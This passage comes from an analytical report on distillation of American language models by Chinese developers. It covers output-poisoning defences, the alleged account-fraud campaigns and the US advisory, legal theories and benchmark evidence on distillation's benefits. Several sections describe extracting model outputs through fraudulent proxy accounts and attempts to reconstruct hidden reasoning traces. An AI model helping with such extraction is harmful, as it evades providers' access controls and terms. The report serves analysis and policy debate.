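Other defences apply only to customers whom the provider suspects. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, a joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, suggests that providers vary their answers, limit the depth of the reasoning, introduce inconsistencies of style, or quietly send the requests to a weaker model. Techzine describes Anthropic's Fable 5 as deliberately unhelpful when it detects distillation. Most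 honest customers notice nothing. But distillers' requests can look like ordinary use, as CNAS notes, so a provider may wrongly suspect an honest customer, who then pays for a worse product and may never find out why. The agencies also want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, presumably because secretly weakening a model would make their test results meaningless.

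The advisory also mentions differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to outputs. Stronger noise gives more protection but makes the answers less accurate.

Antidistillation sampling, the method that Savani and colleagues propose, lets a provider show its traces while making them bad training material. The provider does not know which student will train on them, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. For each possible next token, it estimates Δ, the amount by which training on that token would worsen the stand-in's performance on some chosen set of tasks. It then draws the next token with a probability proportional to

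*p*(token)^(1/τ) × exp(λΔ),

where *p* is the teacher's usual probability, τ is the temperature, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Calculating Δ separately for every token would take far too long. Savani and colleagues instead make a second copy of the stand-in and shift its weights slightly in the direction that makes it worse at the tasks. The tokens that this copy favours more than the original does are, to a close approximation, the ones that would do a student the most harm.

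If λΔ were 1.5 for "guess" in the toy example and zero for the other tokens, the probability of "guess" would rise from 5% to 19%. Distillers and honest customers alike would see the bad advice almost four times as often, so the provider has to find a setting of λ that harms students more than customers. In one experiment, the teacher still answered 70% of questions correctly, while students trained on its traces did worse than before training. When Savani and colleagues tried to get the same effect just by raising the temperature, the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%. The student and the stand-in came from different model families, which suggests that a provider does not need to guess the student's design exactly. But both had only about three billion weights, so the result may not hold for a large developer's models.

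Accuracy also understates what customers lose, because a trace can end in the right answer and still be hard to follow. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) therefore argues that a defence should also preserve the trace's fluency and usefulness. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tries to limit the damage by changing only a few influential parts of each trace. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes a method that rewrites the trace after the teacher produces it. On one test of general knowledge, students trained on the rewritten traces scored about 10%, close to random guessing, while replacing just 30 tokens in each trace had little effect. But Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, compared several defences that alter a model's outputs and found most surprisingly ineffective.

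Even a defence that ruined every trace would block only one of the four ways a distiller can use a teacher. A distiller who uses the teacher to clean data or grade answers needs correct judgements, and so does an honest customer who asks the model to review a contract or code. The provider can withhold those judgements from customers it has identified as distillers, but making them less accurate for everyone would also make the product worse for honest customers. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) concludes that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil, even if they raise the cost or lower the quality of the resulting models, and that governments may need broader policy tools.

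## What Chinese developers are alleged to have taken through APIs

The accusations of January 2025 concerned only DeepSeek and included no figures. DeepSeek responded that September in the peer-reviewed version of its R1 paper, published in *Nature*. It said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It conceded that V3, the model it built R1 from, might have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly, because web pages in its pre-training data contained many of their answers. Outsiders could not check either statement without the training data. In 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each published accusations about their own services, and in September three American security agencies named six Chinese developers.

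### The companies' accusations

In a letter to the House of Representatives' select committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek employees of writing code to collect outputs automatically and of using intermediaries to get around its restrictions, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. The accusation was firmer than earlier reports, which referred to people possibly linked to DeepSeek. Neither Just Security nor Computer Weekly reports how many requests were made or how OpenAI identified the employees.

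A Google report published the same day described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that aimed to reproduce the reasoning of its Gemini model in languages other than English. Computer Weekly does not report whom Google held responsible, so the campaign is weak evidence about Chinese developers.

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so this would have broken its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service.

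| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts aimed at | How Anthropic identified the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions | Request data led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, vision, use of tools and computers | Request data matched senior employees' public profiles |
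| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools | Request data and infrastructure; the timing fitted its product plans |

DeepSeek, the company that had caused the alarm, accounts for less than 1% of the total. MiniMax accounts for most of it, and the evidence against MiniMax is the most detailed. Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Programmers also switch quickly to better models, so this would prove little by itself, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

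Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three attributions, and that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms. It has described its evidence publicly but has not released the records, and SCSP treats the counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic also has a stake in how people interpret the counts, because it supports export controls on chips. In the same post, it argues that the Chinese progress that seems to show these controls are failing depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

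Anthropic's counts could be too low or too high. They leave out any distillation that Anthropic didn't detect. But they may also include unrelated use, because ordinary programmers in China also have to go through resellers to use Claude. Anthropic found one network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, so the totals depend on how well it can separate the two. Even traffic from an AI developer's own staff may not be training data, because they may be using Claude to write software.

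SCSP reports that Anthropic made a larger accusation in June, attributing more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. A provider that checked accounts one at a time would probably notice nothing odd, so it has to look for accounts that behave alike.

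By September Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and other Chinese developers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The February and June disclosures add up to about 45 million. Some of the increase may come from better detection rather than more distillation. Anthropic called the campaigns "suspected".

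Some of the evidence is independent of the accusers. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* reports that Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements, and concluded that Chinese models train on answers from ChatGPT and other American models. In November an unnamed insider told Reuters that Moonshot was turning to Google's and Meta's models for distillation because Claude and ChatGPT had become harder to access, according to Reuters' *US-Embargo wirft China bei KI-Entwicklung offenbar zurück*. Together with Anthropic's detailed attributions, this makes it very likely that several Chinese developers trained on outputs from American models, though the exact quantities are much less certain.

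### The joint advisory

On 8 September 2026 the American government added its own accusations in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of this. They also infer from the campaigns' scale and sophistication that distillation is the core of the six companies' development strategy. This inference is weak, because the amount of data a company collects does not show how much its models learned from it.

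An API provider can see what a customer asks and receives, but not what the customer does with the answers. The agencies claim to know this, and name which American models helped train which Chinese ones. They could have learned it from intelligence they cannot publish, but the advisory's passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot only list models and skills, and do not indicate how the agencies know. Readers can still check whether the dates make the claims possible.

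Not all of the allegations against DeepSeek are possible. The advisory names twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released several versions of each, so the table compares each American model's release date with that of the next version of R1 or V3.

| American models on the list | Release | Next version of R1 or V3 |
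|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | 24 February 2025 | V3-0324, 24 March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | 5 and 7 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, 1 December 2025 |

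"Mid-2025" could loosely include August, when GPT-5 came out, but not the end of September, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. An experimental version of V3.2 appeared on the same day as Sonnet 4.5, too early to have been trained on its outputs, but the final V3.2 could have been. Later versions of V3 can therefore explain why these models are on the list, but only if the campaign continued well past the period the advisory gives. They cannot explain the claim about R1, because its last version dates from May 2025.

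The list is even less help with the original R1, the model that started the debate. Of the models listed, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps "GPT-4 Mini" (not the name of any OpenAI product) were on sale when R1 appeared in January 2025. The list does not include o1, whose reasoning R1 seemed to match. The same problem affects the agencies' complaint that DeepSeek's published training cost leaves out the price of distilled data, because that figure is for the original V3, which is older still.

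The passage on MiniMax contains a similar mistake. The agencies say that in late 2025 MiniMax distilled several models, including Gemini 3 Pro, to improve its M2 model. But MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, before Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, though again a later version could have benefited. The models Moonshot allegedly distilled include GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download, so training on its outputs required no access to OpenAI's API and no deception.

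These errors look like careless compilation, perhaps from reports about different versions of the same models. They do not suggest that the agencies invented the campaigns, and other entries are consistent. StepFun, for instance, could have used all the models on its list in the months given, late 2025 and early 2026. But the errors concern which data trained which model, and this is where the advisory goes beyond what the companies had disclosed. Its claims on that point therefore deserve little weight without other support.

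### Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3

The advisory alleges that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3, which came within 5 ECI points of Fable 5. Anthropic published its safety report on Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot released K3 in July. Moonshot therefore had between three and seven and a half weeks to collect and filter the data, train on it and test the result. In his article on how developers use distillation, Lambert concludes that training on Fable 5's outputs probably had no effect on K3, though it could help later models.

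The agencies' claim is possible despite the timing. MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model suggests that a distiller with accounts already in place can start collecting data at once, and a developer can add a round of supervised fine-tuning late in a model's development. But Moonshot must have finished K3's pre-training, and probably most of its reinforcement learning, with little or no help from Fable 5. The agencies do not say how much data Moonshot took or at which stage it used the data. They and Lambert could both be right if the agencies mean that some of Fable 5's answers went into a final round of training. The dates are strong evidence, however, against any claim that K3 owes its general level of ability to Fable 5.

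The Business Times reports that Moonshot denied in July that distillation explained K3's performance and credited changes to the model's architecture. Better architecture does not rule out distillation, since a developer can use both. The advisory also lists three older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. All three had been on sale for at least nine months before K3 appeared, so Moonshot could have distilled them.

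### Replies from China

China's Foreign Ministry responded to the advisory the next day. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, called the accusations unfounded and attributed China's progress in AI to "high-level technological self-reliance", according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to AP's questions. Alibaba has denied accusations about supplying or diverting chips, but those are separate from Anthropic's count.

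The Commerce Ministry gave a longer reply, translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. The ministry called the charge baseless but mostly defended distillation, describing it as a neutral technique that AI companies everywhere use to let models learn from each other. It said Washington was presenting private companies' commercial interests as a matter of national security. It also objected to the geographical restrictions in American companies' user agreements and threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. It did not say that the six companies had refrained from training on American models, and it did not dispute any specific figure.

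It countered that American companies "extensively distill Chinese models". This is at least partly a different case, because DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that lets others train on its outputs, whereas Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms forbid competitors to do so. SCSP accordingly regards authorisation as the key distinction, and objects to deception and evasion of access controls rather than to distillation itself.

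The charge of a double standard is better supported by American court cases. Sokhansanj recounts that Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models, and that AI companies generally distil each other's models. Computer Weekly reports that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over the use of more than seven million pirated books to train Claude. These cases make it harder for American developers to argue that training on someone else's text without permission is theft, though they have no bearing on whether the Chinese campaigns took place.

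### Why this is not weight theft

As in January 2025, the allegations are about taking models' answers. Neither Anthropic's February 2026 disclosure nor the advisory's account of DeepSeek's and Moonshot's campaigns accuses anyone of copying weights. The label "model theft" does not fit the law well either.

Sokhansanj considers whether copyright or patent law could protect a model against distillation. Copyright could protect the model's code, but a distiller never sees the code. It protects the model's answers only if a human has contributed enough to count as their author. Patent law does not help either, because training on answers does not by itself copy a patented method, and the American developers have not claimed that it does.

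Trade secret law looks more promising, but it protects only information the owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret, and a provider sells ordinary answers to anyone with an account. The best counterargument is that millions of answers together reveal something no normal customer would learn. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a federal appeals court allowed a trade secret claim to proceed against a company that had collected insurance quotes in bulk from a public website, because the company had allegedly acquired enough of a private database to threaten its owner's business. Sokhansanj thinks the comparison fails because that case also involved copied software and a database that existed before anyone queried it.

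He accepts that his conclusion would change if distillers obtained complete hidden reasoning traces, but in July 2026 he saw no evidence that they did. This is probably the weakest step in his argument. Lambert says developers circumvent the API's intended behaviour to extract the reasoning and create fine-tuning data from it. Anthropic says Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces, and OpenAI's later tests on its own models showed that automated attacks could sometimes recover hidden reasoning. A court might well see a hidden trace as a secret, but it might take a different view of reasoning that a model made up afterwards at a customer's request, which need not match the original.

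The companies' terms of service are easier to apply, because distillers plainly broke them. But breaking a contract is not theft, and it has not usually been a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, since the Supreme Court decided *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. The court held that people who are entitled to obtain information do not break that law just by using it for a forbidden purpose. Getting around a block may still be a crime. In *United States v. Cuomo*, another appeals court upheld convictions of people who had entered others' credentials on a public website to reach protected records. Sokhansanj therefore considers false accounts and evasion of bans the best targets for prosecution, though the offence would then be how the distiller got access, not what the new model learned.

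Someone who broke into a developer's servers and copied the weights would be in a much weaker legal position, because they would have entered without permission and taken something the developer guards closely. In practice, the difference may not matter much to a company in China. Just Security notes that American prosecutors would struggle to enforce an indictment there under any law, so it prefers sanctions.

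### Washington's response

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, on 23 April 2026, shortly before President Trump's planned visit to Beijing. The office's director, Michael Kratsios, wrote that the distillation campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. He accepted that legitimate distillation is vital to open models. In the memorandum, the government promised to share what it knew with American developers and help them coordinate their defences, as PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns* reports. The Chinese embassy called the memorandum's claims "pure slander". The State Department then sent a cable naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction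 and distillation’*.

The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* describes the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, proposed by Representative Bill Huizenga. The bill would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models through queries, and then to consider sanctions. The government could add a company to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which requires suppliers to obtain a licence before selling it American technology. The president could also use his emergency economic powers, which extend to blocking a company's assets. The draft also encourages a centre for sharing information about distillation, similar to an arrangement that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had recently begun among themselves.

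The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill without objection in April, but it had not become law by 15 November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. A second, bipartisan bill would have NIST write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

Critics of Huizenga's bill object that it relies too much on breaches of terms of service, which each company writes and can change at will. They also think its public list of offenders would require too little evidence and depend too heavily on what AI companies disclose (何, 2026, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*). They want to limit the offence to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and to require the government to publish a summary of the evidence for each accusation. The advisory's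 impossible dates are a good argument for publishing these summaries. An accused company could respond to a summary of which data trained which model and when, but it can do little to answer a list of names.

The administration has been cautious about sanctions. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but in June the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). On 23 November the Commerce Department did list a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, along with companies linked to Megaspeed, a firm at the centre of a chip scandal. Alibaba said the subsidiary had never diverted restricted chips, according to Bloomberg's *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*. A Commerce Department rule that took effect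 on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Both measures concern compute, but a company with less compute can also train on fewer distilled answers.

The Entity List probably would not stop distillation. Sokhansanj expects sanctions to work better as punishment than as prevention, and Z.ai's history supports him. The Commerce Department listed the company, then called Zhipu AI, in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. If the joint advisory is right, Z.ai had nevertheless taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

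## How much distillation contributes to Chinese models

Several Chinese developers very probably trained on American models' answers, but it is unclear how much their models gained. Premise 1 of the substitution argument holds that a student, meaning a model trained on another model's outputs, gains much of that model's capability, so the evidence has to come from students. The clearest evidence comes from public experiments in which researchers knew what each model was trained on. The students in those experiments are far smaller than Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, so any figure for the Chinese developers involves some guesswork.

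### Imitation before reasoning models

By early 2023 developers were fine-tuning open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some claimed to have come close to ChatGPT itself. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) ran the first careful test of this approach in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained a series of imitators on up to 150 million tokens, starting from base models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights. Crowd workers who did not know which model had written each answer rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and coding, which had right and wrong answers, the imitators did no better than their base models and sometimes did worse. More data of the same kind did not help.

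The imitation models reproduced ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy structure, but not its knowledge. When asked about a technique in reinforcement learning, one of them gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was wrong throughout. A crowd worker without expertise would probably not have noticed the errors.

Two other findings from this study have held up better than the claim in its title. When Gudibande and colleagues trained an imitator only on about 6,000 questions and answers resembling one factual test, it soon approached ChatGPT's accuracy on that test. Using a larger base model also improved the imitators much more than adding imitation data did. Imitation therefore already worked for a narrow skill in 2023, and it was likely to work better for developers with a strong base model. The large Chinese developers of 2026 have such models,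 unlike the hobbyists of 2023.

### What reasoning traces changed

The 2023 data consisted mostly of chat. Reasoning models arrived in late 2024, and their traces turned out to be much better training data. *The Distillation Game* (2026) measured the benefit by training Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, on traces from three commercial models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the Llama model scored 3% after training on questions and final answers, and 52 to 55% after training on traces. Training on summaries of the traces, which are closer to what an ordinary API customer receives, also helped, but less.

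On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, the advantage nearly disappeared. The student scored 11% after training on answers alone and between 12% and 16% after training on traces. Part of the large gain on GSM8K may have come from learning the answer format from the traces. Before any training the student scored below 1%, possibly because it was not giving its answers in the form the test expected.

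The best-known demonstration of distillation used a Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1, as the teacher. When DeepSeek released R1, it also fine-tuned several smaller open models on 800,000 examples that R1 had generated. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports the results. The table shows the students that DeepSeek built from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, alongside R1 and two American models of the time that did not reason at length before answering. AIME is an American school mathematics competition. GPQA Diamond is a set of science questions on which guessing would earn 25%.

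| Model | Weights | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o | Unpublished | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Unpublished | 16.0% | 78.3% | 65.0% |

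The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME. It fell far behind GPT-4o on a coding test and on GPQA, where it did little better than guessing. It kept about a fifth of R1's GPQA points above the guessing level, while the 32-billion-parameter student kept four fifths. As in 2023, narrow skill passed to the student more easily than broad knowledge. Competition mathematics relies on a limited stock of techniques that a model can pick up from examples. GPQA also requires a lot of knowledge of physics, chemistry and biology, which a small model has less room to store.

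DeepSeek's table doesn't show how the students performed before distillation. The start-up Bespoke Labs tested an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 10% on AIME, 74% on MATH and 33% on GPQA (*Bespoke-Stratos*). DeepSeek's student of the same size scored 43%, 89% and 45% in the same tests, somewhat lower than DeepSeek had reported. Distillation probably explains most of the difference but not all of it, because DeepSeek started from a version of Qwen that specialised in mathematics. On the hardest coding problems, the distilled model did no better than the ordinary one, solving 2.4% against 3.3%.

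To compare distillation with reinforcement learning alone, DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model for more than 10,000 reinforcement learning steps without a teacher. This model scored 47% on AIME and 55% on GPQA, while the distilled model of the same size scored 72.6% and 62.1%. For a model this small, distillation was cheaper and produced better results than reinforcement learning.

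A large model can learn to reason without a teacher model. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, by reinforcement learning alone, starting from the base model of V3, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Because V3 might already have absorbed reasoning from the OpenAI answers in its web data, DeepSeek repeated the exercise with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before OpenAI announced o1. Reinforcement learning brought that model to 22% on AIME, compared with 8% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. The method can therefore produce reasoning in a model that was not trained on another model's reasoning traces, although this model scored far below R1.

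### Epoch AI's estimate

Test scores do not directly answer the question that matters most to Chinese developers, which is how much compute distillation can save them. Epoch AI tried to estimate this in April 2026. It took the gap between the leading American companies and their poorer rivals to be about tenfold: in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai together. Epoch AI's weakly held guess is that distillation lets a developer reach nearly the same broad capabilities with several times less compute, but not with ten times less. If the saving is a factor *k*, then

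remaining gap = 10 / *k*,

so a fourfold saving, for example, would leave the distiller in the position of a company with two and a half times less compute than the leader.

Epoch AI compared models distilled from R1 with ordinary Qwen models. It estimated that an ordinary model would need several times more pre-training to match their scores on GPQA, and several orders of magnitude more on MATH. Judging by mathematics alone would therefore greatly overestimate what distillation can do in general. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the distilled models learned by supervised fine-tuning on R1's text. Epoch AI thought they had learned from R1's full probability distributions, which would have made the result a poor guide to what an API customer can achieve. The result is therefore more relevant to distillation through an API than Epoch AI supposed, although the distilled models saw R1's complete reasoning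 traces and American providers hide their models' traces.

The second piece of evidence is Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Training compute is roughly

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens, so at a fixed size a sixth of the tokens means a sixth of the compute. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's recipe, and sixfold is therefore an upper bound on its contribution.

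The third is OpenAI's "mini" models, which OpenAI distils from its larger ones. Epoch AI thinks, based on their speed, that they may have several times fewer weights, yet people who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. This is the weakest of the three, partly because people comparing answers can miss gaps in knowledge. Crowd workers in 2023 saw little difference between ChatGPT and imitators with far less knowledge, and Epoch AI notes that the mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of knowledge. OpenAI can also train its own student models with probabilities and quantities of data that no customer could buy.

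Epoch AI cautions that distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in general use, that providers can reserve their best models for chosen customers, and that a developer still has to carry out large-scale reinforcement learning itself. Distillation also works less well as the student shrinks, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. The 7-billion-weight student is almost a hundred times smaller than R1 by total weights, but about five times smaller if one counts only the 37 billion weights R1 uses for any one token.

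Another reason to think the advantage over American developers is smaller than the saving is that American companies also distil, from their own best models. As Epoch AI stresses, a method closes a gap only if it helps the poorer company more than the richer one. The estimates compare a distilled model with an undistilled one, but a Chinese developer competes with models whose makers have already made much of the same saving. Its additional gain is access to a teacher model that it did not have to build.

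### How much data the exchanges represent

Anthropic's February 2026 disclosure counted about 16 million exchanges but did not count tokens. In a reply on Interconnects, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which would make the total 160 to 400 billion tokens. For comparison, CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate that R1's entire supervised fine-tuning dataset had 6.4 billion tokens. The table applies Lambert's assumption to each company.

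| Company | Tokens, in billions | Multiple of R1's fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1.5 to 3.75 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Moonshot AI | 34 to 85 | 5 to 13 |
| MiniMax | 130 to 325 | 20 to 51 |
| All three | 160 to 400 | 25 to 63 |

These figures don't support CNAS's claim that, even divided among the three companies, the tokens exceed R1's set "by orders of magnitude". An equal share would be roughly 8 to 21 times the size of R1's set. MiniMax's actual share was at most about 50 times its size, and DeepSeek's was smaller than the set. Epoch AI's own article gives a lower figure of 4 billion tokens for the data used to train R1's students, because it assumes 5,000 tokens for each of the 800,000 examples. Using that figure raises the multiples by 60%, but DeepSeek's share is still smaller than the set.

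All of this depends on the number of tokens in an exchange, which is a guess. A request to grade an answer might return a few words, while a step in a long programming task might include the entire conversation so far, much of which Claude did not write. In their joint advisory, the American security agencies mention only "billions of tokens" in "millions" of requests for all six companies they name. Taken literally, these figures suggest closer to a thousand tokens per exchange, though the wording is probably loose.

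Lambert thinks that 150 to 400 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. He worked on Olmo 3, whose fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens, and considers ten times as many a reasonable next step. But he calls quantity a crude measure of impact. Developers often use many tokens to clean or rewrite existing data and keep only a small, refined part. Researchers have also seen many cases in which a particular teacher model's outputs unexpectedly made the student model worse, so learning how to use them is itself a research problem.

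Experiments also show that the number of training examples is a poor guide to how much a model gains from distillation. Bespoke Labs fine-tuned the ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on only 17,000 examples, about 2% of the number DeepSeek used. Its scores rose to 20% on AIME, 82% on MATH and 38% on GPQA, closing between 30% and 51% of the gap between the ordinary model and DeepSeek's student. *Beyond Scaling Law* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that did better on AIME than the amount of its training data would predict, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because its developers started from one of R1's students, which had already learned from 800,000 examples.

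### Central or merely useful

NSA, CISA and FBI regard distillation as the core of the six companies' strategy and claim that it gives them much shorter development times and lower costs, but put no figure on either. CNAS argues that it would be strange for competent firms in a ruthless market to go to so much trouble for nothing. It also quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who said that Chinese AI companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts". This is good evidence that distillation is worth its cost, but that cost is low compared with that of a large computing cluster, so the benefit need not be large. *On Kimi K3*, a July 2026 review of that model, says that Moonshot would clearly distil even if it helped only a little.

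CNAS's better argument is that China's data industry is weak. American developers buy expert-written examples and practice environments from companies such as Scale AI and Mechanize. China has few equivalents, so its developers may be distilling American models instead. The investor Kevin Xu, who visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in 2026, describes the same shortage in Interconnected. One team told him it had tried Chinese data vendors and found the quality poor. Yet he concludes that an end to distillation would be only a temporary setback, because a data industry depends more on customers than on scarce technology, and he expects Chinese demand would soon create one.

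Xu also expected a cut-off to hurt independent developers such as Moonshot much more than companies like Alibaba, which can draw on data from their other businesses. This part of his argument now looks weak, because the exchanges that Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba's affiliates over about six weeks outnumbered those in its whole February disclosure. Alibaba may still need distillation less than Moonshot does, but its own data was evidently not enough to replace it.

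Much of the disagreement comes from comparing distilled data with different alternatives. Traces from a strong model can help a great deal when the alternative is no such data, as the models distilled from R1 show. They help less when the alternative is the best available replacement, such as traces from open-weight models, checked solutions from the developer's own models, or work by paid experts. Premise 1 concerns the first comparison, and the evidence supports it well for mathematics and similar skills. The second comparison determines how far Chinese developers would fall back if American companies managed to shut them out, and Xu's answer to that question is plausible but untested.

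Lambert thinks distillation helps Chinese post-training but isn't crucial to it. His main reason is the growth of reinforcement learning, in which the student model must produce its own attempts. When post-training was mostly supervised fine-tuning, a teacher's examples could supply most of the improvement over the base model. Reinforcement learning now supplies a growing share, and Lambert expects that trend to continue. Distillation can still help a model get started in a new field. He gives the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American companies are far ahead.

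R1-Zero supports him, since it learned to reason without a teacher model. The comparison between the two 32-billion-parameter models is less favourable to him, because the distilled one clearly won. Each method's share of the improvement is also hard to determine, because good examples make the later reinforcement learning more productive. Even if distillation's share is falling, its benefit could be constant or growing, because the total improvement from post-training has grown.

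DeepSeek seems to support Lambert's side. It accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure, and Lambert expected so few samples to have a negligible effect on V4. V4 Pro still came within about eight months of the frontier in CAISI's tests. MiniMax made almost ninety times as many exchanges as DeepSeek, but Moonshot produced Kimi K3. However much distillation contributes, the volume of data taken from Claude does not determine which Chinese developer does best.

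The small count is much weaker evidence that DeepSeek did not use the outputs of American models. It covers only what Anthropic detected on its own service, and the joint advisory says DeepSeek distilled twelve models, eight of which belong to other companies. DeepSeek could also have learned from Claude indirectly, since CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model and published the result, others can freely distil that result.

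Kimi K3 renewed the dispute in July 2026, when Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of developing it by copying Claude Fable 5. He offered no specific evidence, according to Dir.bg's *Разследване*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent supported him, saying that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones, but his department did not explain what these were. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers criticized the lack of evidence, and that some pointed instead to K3's technical innovations. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that the results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone" (quoted in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*). He is surely right, but this rules out only the most extreme accusation,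 that K3 owes its results entirely to distillation.

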